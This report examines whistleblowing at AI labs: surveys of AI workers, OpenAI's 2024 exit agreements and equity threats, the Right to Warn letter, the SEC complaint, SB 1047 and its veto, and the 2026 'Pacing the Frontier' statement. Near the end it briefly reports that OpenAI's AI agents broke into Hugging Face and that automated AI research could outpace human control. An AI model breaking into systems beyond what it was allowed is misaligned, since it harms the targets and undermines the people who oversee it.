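Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. A legislator who meets a whistleblower may therefore be hearing from someone whose earlier reports achieved little. Managers could have failed to act because they wanted to hide the problem, or because they checked and found none.

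Beri and Baker acknowledge that their cases are all successful ones, meaning that the whistleblower's report had some effect on the wrongdoing, and that famous cases are overrepresented. Retaliation could have made some of them famous. The sample is also small. Even if it were perfectly representative, a figure near 60% from 30 cases would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

### Surveys of AI workers and the public

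AI workers report similar fears. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting.

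The 82% would include anyone who doubted a sales claim but stayed silent, because the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. Mousicos also describes the respondents as AI workers, which can include many people who have never worked at a frontier lab. The fear of blacklisting still matters for lawmakers, because banning retaliation by one employer does little to make other companies hire a whistleblower.

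In the Movchan survey, 72% also said they would personally support a pause on AI capabilities, which is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, found that people working in AI or machine learning were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. But heavily regulated development was the most popular option in that group, so some respondents must have supported both. Either survey may have reached an unusual set of workers, so legislators should be wary of anyone who cites one of them as the view of "AI employees".

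A better survey would need to confirm where respondents work without frightening them off. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, designed an anonymous questionnaire for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To detect impostors, the questionnaire includes trivial questions that only someone who works at these companies should be able to answer.

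Interviews may help explain why lab staff might avoid official channels. Many of the current and former insiders interviewed for *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. These are individual accounts collected for a campaign, so they show that the problem exists at some labs but not how common it is.

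Anonymous disclosure may be more common in AI than among the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, of whom only 13% sought anonymity. AIWI counted sixteen cases in twelve months in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, compared with six named cases over several years. Of the six named people, three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, one still works for the company, and one won legal vindication but cannot find work. Dyck and colleagues found that reputation was generally a weak incentive to expose fraud, except for journalists in large cases. It may be a stronger incentive in AI if critics can easily find funding and an audience.

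Public surveys reveal little about whether people believe lab employees more than lab statements. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% of Americans in an Anthropic survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But someone could believe a company's test results and still not want it to make those decisions.

Bryson Gillette asked people whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies ranked highest, and one in five respondents trusted nobody. The survey combined "AI company executives and engineers" into a single answer, so respondents could not say they trusted the engineers but distrusted the executives. Among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do, this combined group was as trusted as researchers at universities and nonprofits.

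### What carries over to warnings about AI

A fraud investigator can compare an allegation with ledgers, bank records and a legal definition of fraud. Some claims about what employees observed at frontier labs, such as Saunders's account of OpenAI's security gaps, can similarly be checked against company records. For claims like these, the fraud research gives lawmakers good reason to expect that insiders will reveal things official monitors miss. But the whistleblowers Call and colleagues studied were helping agencies that could demand records and impose penalties. A committee that hears an employee but never requests the company's records benefits much less from the insider's help.

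Many of the practices that lab insiders criticise may be legal. Shortening a safety test, unlike falsifying accounts, may break no rule. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay whistleblowers a share of any sanction that results from their reports, as the SEC does. That could work well once there are AI regulations to violate, but an employee who reports a dangerous practice that no law forbids would receive nothing.

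Forecast claims are even further from anything these studies tested. In at least 90% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and in 80% the wrongdoing was still going on. No employee can have that kind of knowledge of a future loss of control over AI. The closest parallel is probably the 20% of cases that involved safety violations, because an employee can report a hazard before it injures anyone. But there are only six of these cases, all from lists of notable whistleblowers, which are unlikely to include people whose warnings proved mistaken.

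## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Lawmakers could therefore infer little from former employees' silence. In June, a few weeks after a journalist exposed the terms, thirteen current and former lab employees asked AI companies to give up such agreements and protect staff who warn about risks.

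### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity that vested over time. They tended to assume that the company could not take back vested equity, just as it could not take back salary it had already paid. But OpenAI was private, so they could sell their equity only when the company arranged an opportunity such as a tender offer, an organised sale to investors.

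Employees who resigned received a separation letter and a release to sign. According to documents that Vox obtained, the letter gave anyone with vested units 60 days to sign "in order to retain such Units". The release waived legal claims against the company. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that it also barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who signed could still lose their equity if they later spoke out.

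In practice the deadline could be much shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and the other asked for two, but company representatives pushed back. They told the second that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee declined the first agreement and sought a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers unless he signed, which meant he might never be able to sell them.

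OpenAI's ban on criticism went further than the trade secret agreements that many companies require. As the legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out, it covered opinions based on public facts. An engineer who had signed could not safely tell a newspaper that a published safety report looked thin. In return for signing, the engineer received only equity that had already vested.

### What Kokotajlo was prepared to lose

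Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress for OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and was ready to give it all up, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the NZ Herald. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces in full a statement in which Kokotajlo says that he and his wife thought hard about the choice. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

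He kept the money because OpenAI dropped the threat after the terms became public, but he had expected to lose it when he made his choice. He was willing to lose it so that he could criticise OpenAI later, and he had not yet decided what he would say, so his refusal is weak evidence for any particular claim he has made since.

Other former employees felt less constrained by the contract, since a threat to take back equity mostly silences people who read it closely and believe it. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR after leaving OpenAI, signed the release and sold all her equity in 2023. In comments that Zvi quotes, she says it probably never occurred to her that OpenAI could take the equity back, and that she assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers have since told her that the agreement was probably unenforceable.

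### What the leaked documents showed about executives

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's article appeared. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

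Vox then published documents that made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that banned criticism. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled employees' equity. The papers repeated the 60-day condition, let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

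Altman's signature shows that he approved the incorporation papers, but they were long, and he could have signed them on a lawyer's advice without noticing the passages on equity. That explanation is less plausible for Kwon, because the separation letter stated the condition in plain language.

The claim that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity may well be true, but Vox reports that most of the former employees gave in to the threat and signed. The former employees were right about the terms and had documents to prove it. OpenAI first told Piper that it would not cancel the equity of people who refused to sign, which contradicted what its representatives had been telling departing staff that spring.

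### How OpenAI changed course

OpenAI reversed the policy in less than a week. On 22 May it told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the old ones, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. The next day it told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), which also reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

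The wording of these messages varied. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he asked permission before telling anyone he had been released. OpenAI told William Saunders only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Barnes noted that her contract could be changed only by a document that both sides signed, so it was unclear whether an email had legal force. Even so, about half a dozen former employees whom Piper knew told her that OpenAI had released them. She thought that Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, was still bound because of the exception for mutual agreements, and that the leaders of Anthropic who had once worked at OpenAI probably were too.

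OpenAI also kept some power over when former employees could sell their equity. It told Vox that they had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. But in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity while current employees could sell up to $10 million, according to CNBC reporting that Zvi quotes.

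The largest remaining restriction was confidentiality. Barnes considered it a bigger obstacle than the ban on criticism, because a nondisclosure agreement already covers whatever an employee observed inside the company. After May 2024, a former employee could say that she no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, but she still risked a lawsuit if she described the meeting that had changed her mind. A legislator would usually find her account of the meeting more useful than her opinion of the leaders.

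### The signatories and their argument

The letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, addressed both restrictions. Eleven of its thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI.

| Company | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
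| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The five named former OpenAI employees were Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other named signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter from outside the labs. Their endorsements drew attention to it and showed that leading researchers took the risks seriously, but added no new evidence about what was happening inside the labs.

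The letter's central argument is that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while no law yet regulates many of the risks from AI. Hilton gave an example in a statement accompanying the letter. OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing its models for serious dangers. If the testing team had too little time to do the tests properly, OpenAI might be breaking its own promise without breaking any law. An employee who noticed could complain only to OpenAI, and might face dismissal and a lawsuit for telling anyone else.

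A month later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). A company representative said OpenAI had "squeezed" the tests into a week. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Post judged that OpenAI had undermined a voluntary safety pledge to the White House. Breaking a voluntary pledge is not normally a crime, so an employee who reported it could not count on whistleblower law for protection.

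The *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. They should not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They should give current and former staff a way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation, with anonymity that staff can verify.
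3. They should support open criticism and let staff take concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Once a good anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then, they should be free to go public.

### The companies' replies

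OpenAI did not accept or reject the four requests. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The hotline met part of the second request, but it is no substitute for the independent organisation that the letter asked for. Google declined to comment to the New York Times. Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Washington Post (Verma and Tiku, *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*).

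Joshua Achiam of OpenAI gave a fuller answer, which Zvi quotes. Achiam agreed that some form of whistleblower protection is necessary, but called the letter's request about confidential information "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit, and that some of frontier labs' secrets are dangerous in themselves. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later disclose what they heard. In his view, labs had long tolerated public worry about AI on the one condition that nobody leaked, and the letter put that bargain at risk.

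Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed about the meetings. She said colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that such trust is possible, though she was describing objections raised inside the company, not leaks.

Achiam's objection to leaks is stronger. The letter tells staff to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and to use any adequate internal process, but it does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee whose board listened carefully and then disagreed might conclude that the process had failed. The request about last-resort disclosure also lacks the explicit protection for trade secrets that the request for open criticism includes. Zvi supported the other three requests but thought this one went too far. He preferred a regulator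 that could receive confidential information privately, so that someone outside the company could examine a danger without exposing the company's secrets to competitors. In 2024 the signatories could not rely on such a regulator, which is partly why they asked for a right to go public.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have since lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, also arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That objection is much weaker against a law that protects only confidential reports to a government agency.

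The phrase "risk-related concerns" is also vague. The letter never defines it, and the risks it lists range from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction. Read broadly, it could cover an employee who leaks a product plan because the product might put people out of work. Hilton wanted a broad phrase because he hoped to win support from people worried about many kinds of harm. A broad phrase does little damage when the company is only promising to tolerate criticism, but for confidential disclosures, a narrower test would be easier to defend, such as a broken safety commitment or a specific danger to people's lives.

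Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer complained in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signatories offered few details, and found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed that the version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Microsoft denied the allegation, saying the tests had used no OpenAI models, but later reversed its denial, according to a letter to Altman that Senator Warren's office (2024) published.

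Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the letter's lack of detail. However, a signatory with nothing to reveal could offer the same explanation. Nanda said he had no current warning to give about either of his employers and had signed because labs building such consequential technology must earn public trust. The letter is therefore better read as a policy proposal than as evidence that any lab was hiding a particular danger.

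### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also turned to existing law. On 1 July 2024, their lawyers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the SEC, asking for an investigation into the company's contracts. They had already filed a formal complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

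The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The rule applies to both private and public companies. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements secret, and had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

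These were allegations by the whistleblowers' lawyers, not findings by the SEC, but the agency could assess them by comparing the contracts with the rule, without having to judge AI risk. OpenAI's changes in May would not necessarily have ended the matter. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a restrictive confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to correct it. The lawyers wanted fines for past violations as well as new contracts, and they asked the SEC to make companies tell all current and former staff that the illegal terms were void.

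Even complete success would have given the Right to Warn signatories only part of what they wanted, because the rule protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. It would help an employee who believed that OpenAI had misled investors about safety, but not one who told a newspaper about a dangerous model that the company had described accurately.

### Letters from Congress

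Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman on 22 July to ask about safety and the treatment of employees. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases, as NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reported.

Staff for Grassley, a Republican with a long record of supporting whistleblowers, asked OpenAI for its agreements twice in July but did not receive them. In a letter of 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts, the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023, and the number of times employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities, with the company's response to each request. The last item was relevant to the SEC complaint because, if OpenAI had required consent, its files might show who had asked for it and whether the company had refused.

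OpenAI told the Washington Post that its policy protected the right to report to any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. The statement described the new rules but did not provide the record of past requests that Grassley wanted.

On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked how many reports the anonymous hotline had received since it opened in March, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. They also asked whether the employee handbook, which permitted reports to government, would prevail over an employment contract that did not. A lawyer advising an employee would want to know, because the handbook's promise may offer little protection if the contract overrides it.

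The congressional letter wrongly said that a group of current and former employees had announced in the open letter that they had "lost confidence" in OpenAI's responsibility. The words came from Kokotajlo's resignation email to his team, and the open letter never singles out OpenAI for criticism. The mistake was significant because it attributed one man's judgement to thirteen people, including Nanda, who had said he was not criticising his employers.

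### Which requests the labs have met

OpenAI and Anthropic have met parts of the first three requests, but neither has publicly accepted the fourth. Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed too little for outsiders to judge.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism or threats to vested equity | Mostly met | Gave up bans on criticism in severance agreements | Unconfirmed |
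| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met | Partly met | Unconfirmed |
| Freedom to raise concerns outside the company | Met for government agencies, not for the public | Some protection, by its own account | Unconfirmed |
| No retaliation for last-resort disclosure of confidential information | No public commitment | No public commitment | No public commitment |

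OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. That version offers an anonymous hotline, forbids staff to try to identify anyone who uses it, and sends some categories of complaint to the board's audit committee (OpenAI, 2024). It allows reports to government agencies but does not cover going to the press. The policy defines AI safety concerns as breaches of law, regulation or company policy. It refers complaints about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for them. An employee who thought a launch was dangerous but within the rules could therefore be referred to the people planning it.

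OpenAI's revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) goes further, asking staff to report good-faith safety concerns that discussion has not resolved, as a category separate from misconduct. It also counts isolating someone for raising a concern as retaliation. It excludes honest feedback and "performance management", so a critic and the company could disagree over whether a bad review was retaliation.

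Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The company also runs an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It published the policy for that channel in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called the policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of those rules. Anthropic told the institute that its wider, unpublished policy protects some reports to outsiders.

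Before Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, AIWI described OpenAI as the only AI company that had done so. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI told the institute that it had a policy but kept it private. A private policy may still protect employees well, but legislators cannot compare it with the company's public promises, and a worried employee has to look it up on the company's own systems.

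## Staff letters to lawmakers on SB 1047 and on pacing AI development

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill that would have turned part of the Right to Warn letter into law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Two former OpenAI employees wrote in support, and so did more than a hundred current and former lab staff, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In July 2026, a much larger group of lab employees asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly agreed with them.

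### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes rather than everyday harms such as biased hiring software. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered large models given further training that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

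The bill required developers to guard against "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model committed with little human supervision also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

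SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The public would have seen a redacted copy of the protocol, and the state attorney general could have asked for the full one. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

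Fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation. But the attorney general could have sought these fines only if the violation had led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped a test without causing such harm or danger might have faced a court order, but not a fine on that scale.

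### The whistleblower clause

SB 1047 addressed the gap in whistleblower law that the Right to Warn signatories had complained about. It would have barred companies from using contracts to stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from punishing employees who did so, even if the company had broken no law. Contractors, corporate officers and unpaid safety advisers would have had the same protection.

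Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who used it a monthly update on the investigation. They would have had to show the reports at least once a quarter to the directors and officers not implicated in them.

The clause did not protect people who went to a newspaper or testified to a legislature, so it fell well short of the right to public disclosure that the June letter had asked for. But it avoided the strongest objection to that letter, that employees might expose a lab's secrets to its competitors. The attorney general could publish a complaint only after removing confidential information and anything that could endanger the public.

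The June letter helped shape the bill's whistleblower protections. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing two weeks after the letter appeared, opens with a passage from the letter. The committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, and legislators added them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add them because people in the industry felt muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. When the insiders described these agreements, they were describing their own contracts, which Vox had already published.

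Kokotajlo believed that the bill would have prevented Microsoft's unapproved test of an OpenAI model in India in 2022, or led an employee to report it promptly. It is unclear whether the bill's testing rules would have applied, because OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4. If they did not apply, the bill's whistleblower clause would have covered an employee only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the test, which was run in a search engine on a few thousand people, risked a catastrophe.

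### What the companies told lawmakers

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, a week before the final votes, to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, which federal agencies are better equipped to handle than a state attorney general. He warned that different rules in each state would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. He also said OpenAI supported the bill's focus on developing frontier AI safely.

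Kwon objected to who would enforce the rules, but hardly to the rules themselves. He gave no reason why labs should not test their models for critical harms or be able to shut them down, and he never mentioned whistleblowers. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This reply was slightly unfair, because Kwon had criticised the powers the bill gave to state officials.

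Meta's objection was more specific to its business. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and it argued that developers would stop releasing software this way if the law held them responsible for whatever other people did with it. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care over many modified copies of its model, including copies on other people's computers, but the developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled.

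Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta, so one of the outlets may have confused the companies. Both companies had written to Wiener with concerns. The Markup found that the large technology companies had said little about the whistleblower clause, even in long letters, and Google declined to comment on it. Attacking that clause would have been awkward so soon after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements.

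In July, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, including by dropping a planned state agency for frontier models. They accepted many of its amendments and rejected many others. On the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. News reports often described this simply as "support".

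Anthropic's judgement helps in assessing its competitors' claims about the burden. Anthropic would have had to run the same tests and pay for the same audits, so it had little reason to understate its own burden. It could still have gained if the rules hurt its rivals more, as they might have hurt a company like Meta that released its models for anyone to modify.

### The letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo

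The day after Kwon wrote to Wiener, two former OpenAI employees responded in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against the bill.

Most of their evidence about OpenAI was already public. They cited the exit agreements, the test in India, a security breach, the dismissal of a colleague who had raised security concerns, and the departure of leading safety researchers, and they linked to press reports for nearly all of it. For the test in India, they linked to the New York Times interview in which Kokotajlo had made the allegation. He had told the newspaper that he heard about the test from others, but the letter presents it as fact.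 The article and the letter are therefore not independent sources, although Microsoft's reversal of its denial does support his account.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused OpenAI of opposing duties that it claimed to accept. Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI, and OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. They wrote that these commitments already covered most of what SB 1047 required. The main difference, in their view, was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their promises and hold them accountable if they were not.

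Kwon's letter supports part of this accusation. He cited the White House commitments and wrote that they reinforced OpenAI's existing practices. If so, the bill's testing rules should have required fairly little change at OpenAI. But the bill would also have required annual outside audits, signed statements of compliance, and incident reports to a state official who could sue the company. A company that intended to test its models could still object to having a judge decide whether its tests were good enough.

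OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 gives lawmakers a reason to put little weight on the company's promises, because the bill would have penalized it for breaking them. The opposition does not show that OpenAI planned to break them.

OpenAI could answer that it wanted Congress to pass such a law instead. Kwon named three federal bills that the company had endorsed. As he described them, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI development, the third funded education about AI, and none imposed a safety duty on AI labs. Saunders and Kokotajlo were right that the federal bills were no substitute for SB 1047, and checking this required no inside knowledge of OpenAI.

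Elsewhere, Saunders and Kokotajlo claimed to know what OpenAI was thinking, writing that the company "knows as much" about the weakness of the federal bills and that its fears of an exodus from California were "contrived". Both men had resigned months before Kwon wrote his letter, so they were inferring OpenAI's motives from outside. Kwon may have sincerely believed that companies would leave. But as the two men pointed out, the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office to Texas.

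*Disappointed but not surprised* reported that an OpenAI representative told TechCrunch the company strongly disagreed with how the letter described its position. The representative again pointed to the federal bills and repeated that Washington should regulate frontier AI because of its importance for national security and competitiveness. This left it unclear why California should wait for Congress to act if OpenAI already did most of what the state bill required.

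The bill's supporters also used the letter in their campaign, posting it on their website as *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). The bill's sponsors later offered journalists interviews with Saunders, so legislators who heard from both him and the sponsors should not have treated them as entirely independent sources.

### The staff statement of 9 September

By 9 September both houses had passed the bill, and Newsom had three weeks left to decide whether to sign it. That day a larger group of current and former lab employees endorsed it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* quotes their statement, in which they warn that the most powerful models may soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and build reasonable safeguards.

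Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories to the statement, while Axios put the number at around 120. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, gave it as more than 120 on 29 September in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Most likely, 113 people had signed when the statement appeared, Axios rounded the number, and others added their names later in the month.

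Most of the 113 signatories were not contradicting a current employer. The San Francisco Standard, quoted by Tech.co, counted 37 who worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Tech.co mentions anonymous signatories separately, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

The better-known signers mostly had less at stake. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was agreeing with his company's cautious verdict on SB 1047. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had backed the bill. Geoffrey Hinton had already left Google.

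The 37 took a risk, though probably a smaller one than Kokotajlo took when he refused to sign his exit agreement. They signed as a group, and their letter used moderate language to support a bill that had already passed. OpenAI had also dropped its ban on criticism in May, which may help explain why 15 of its current employees signed, apparently by name, when none of the current OpenAI staff who signed the June letter had given their names.

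The signatories' warning about biological weapons is a forecast, and their support for the bill is a policy position. They were most credible when they said that testing was feasible, because some of them worked at companies that run such tests. This experience did not make them experts on the companies' other arguments, such as the claim that small businesses would suffer if Meta stopped giving its models away.

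Nobody published how many people were invited to sign or how many declined. The statement therefore shows that opposition to the companies' position existed at all three firms, but not how common it was.

### The governor's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It would also have imposed strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

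Newsom accepted only part of the companies' case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that the state might well need to act alone if Congress did not, which contradicted the core of Kwon's letter. But he shared the industry's worry about holding back innovation, and he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

He did not mention lab employees, whistleblowers or the two letters in the message. He accepted that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors", which is close to the insiders' view that voluntary promises are not enough. But he did not discuss whether employees would be the first to know about a danger, or whether they needed protection to report it.

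Newsom's objection about size also fit the whistleblower clause poorly. Any company that developed a covered model would have had to protect staff who reported a critical risk from any of its models, however small. The objection still applied in part, because the clause would not have covered companies that made only small models. Newsom could not have kept the clause alone, because a California governor has to sign or reject a bill of this kind as a whole. He could have asked legislators to pass the clause as a separate bill, but his veto message contains no such request.

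Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the text. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can be too strict with harmless uses of large models and too lenient with dangerous small ones.

The veto is weak evidence about whether Newsom believed the insiders. He could have accepted everything Saunders and Kokotajlo said about OpenAI and still thought that SB 1047 applied to the wrong set of models. Exactly a year later, California enacted a different law, SB 53, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) summarises as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks.

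### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, lab employees published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A week later it had more than 1,300, according to *STATEMENT* (2026) from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office.

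The signatories worried that AI companies might soon automate AI research. If AI systems designed and trained their successors, each generation could arrive faster than the last, and people might lose the ability to understand or control them. The signatories wrote that society might need to gain time by slowing development, but that competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone.

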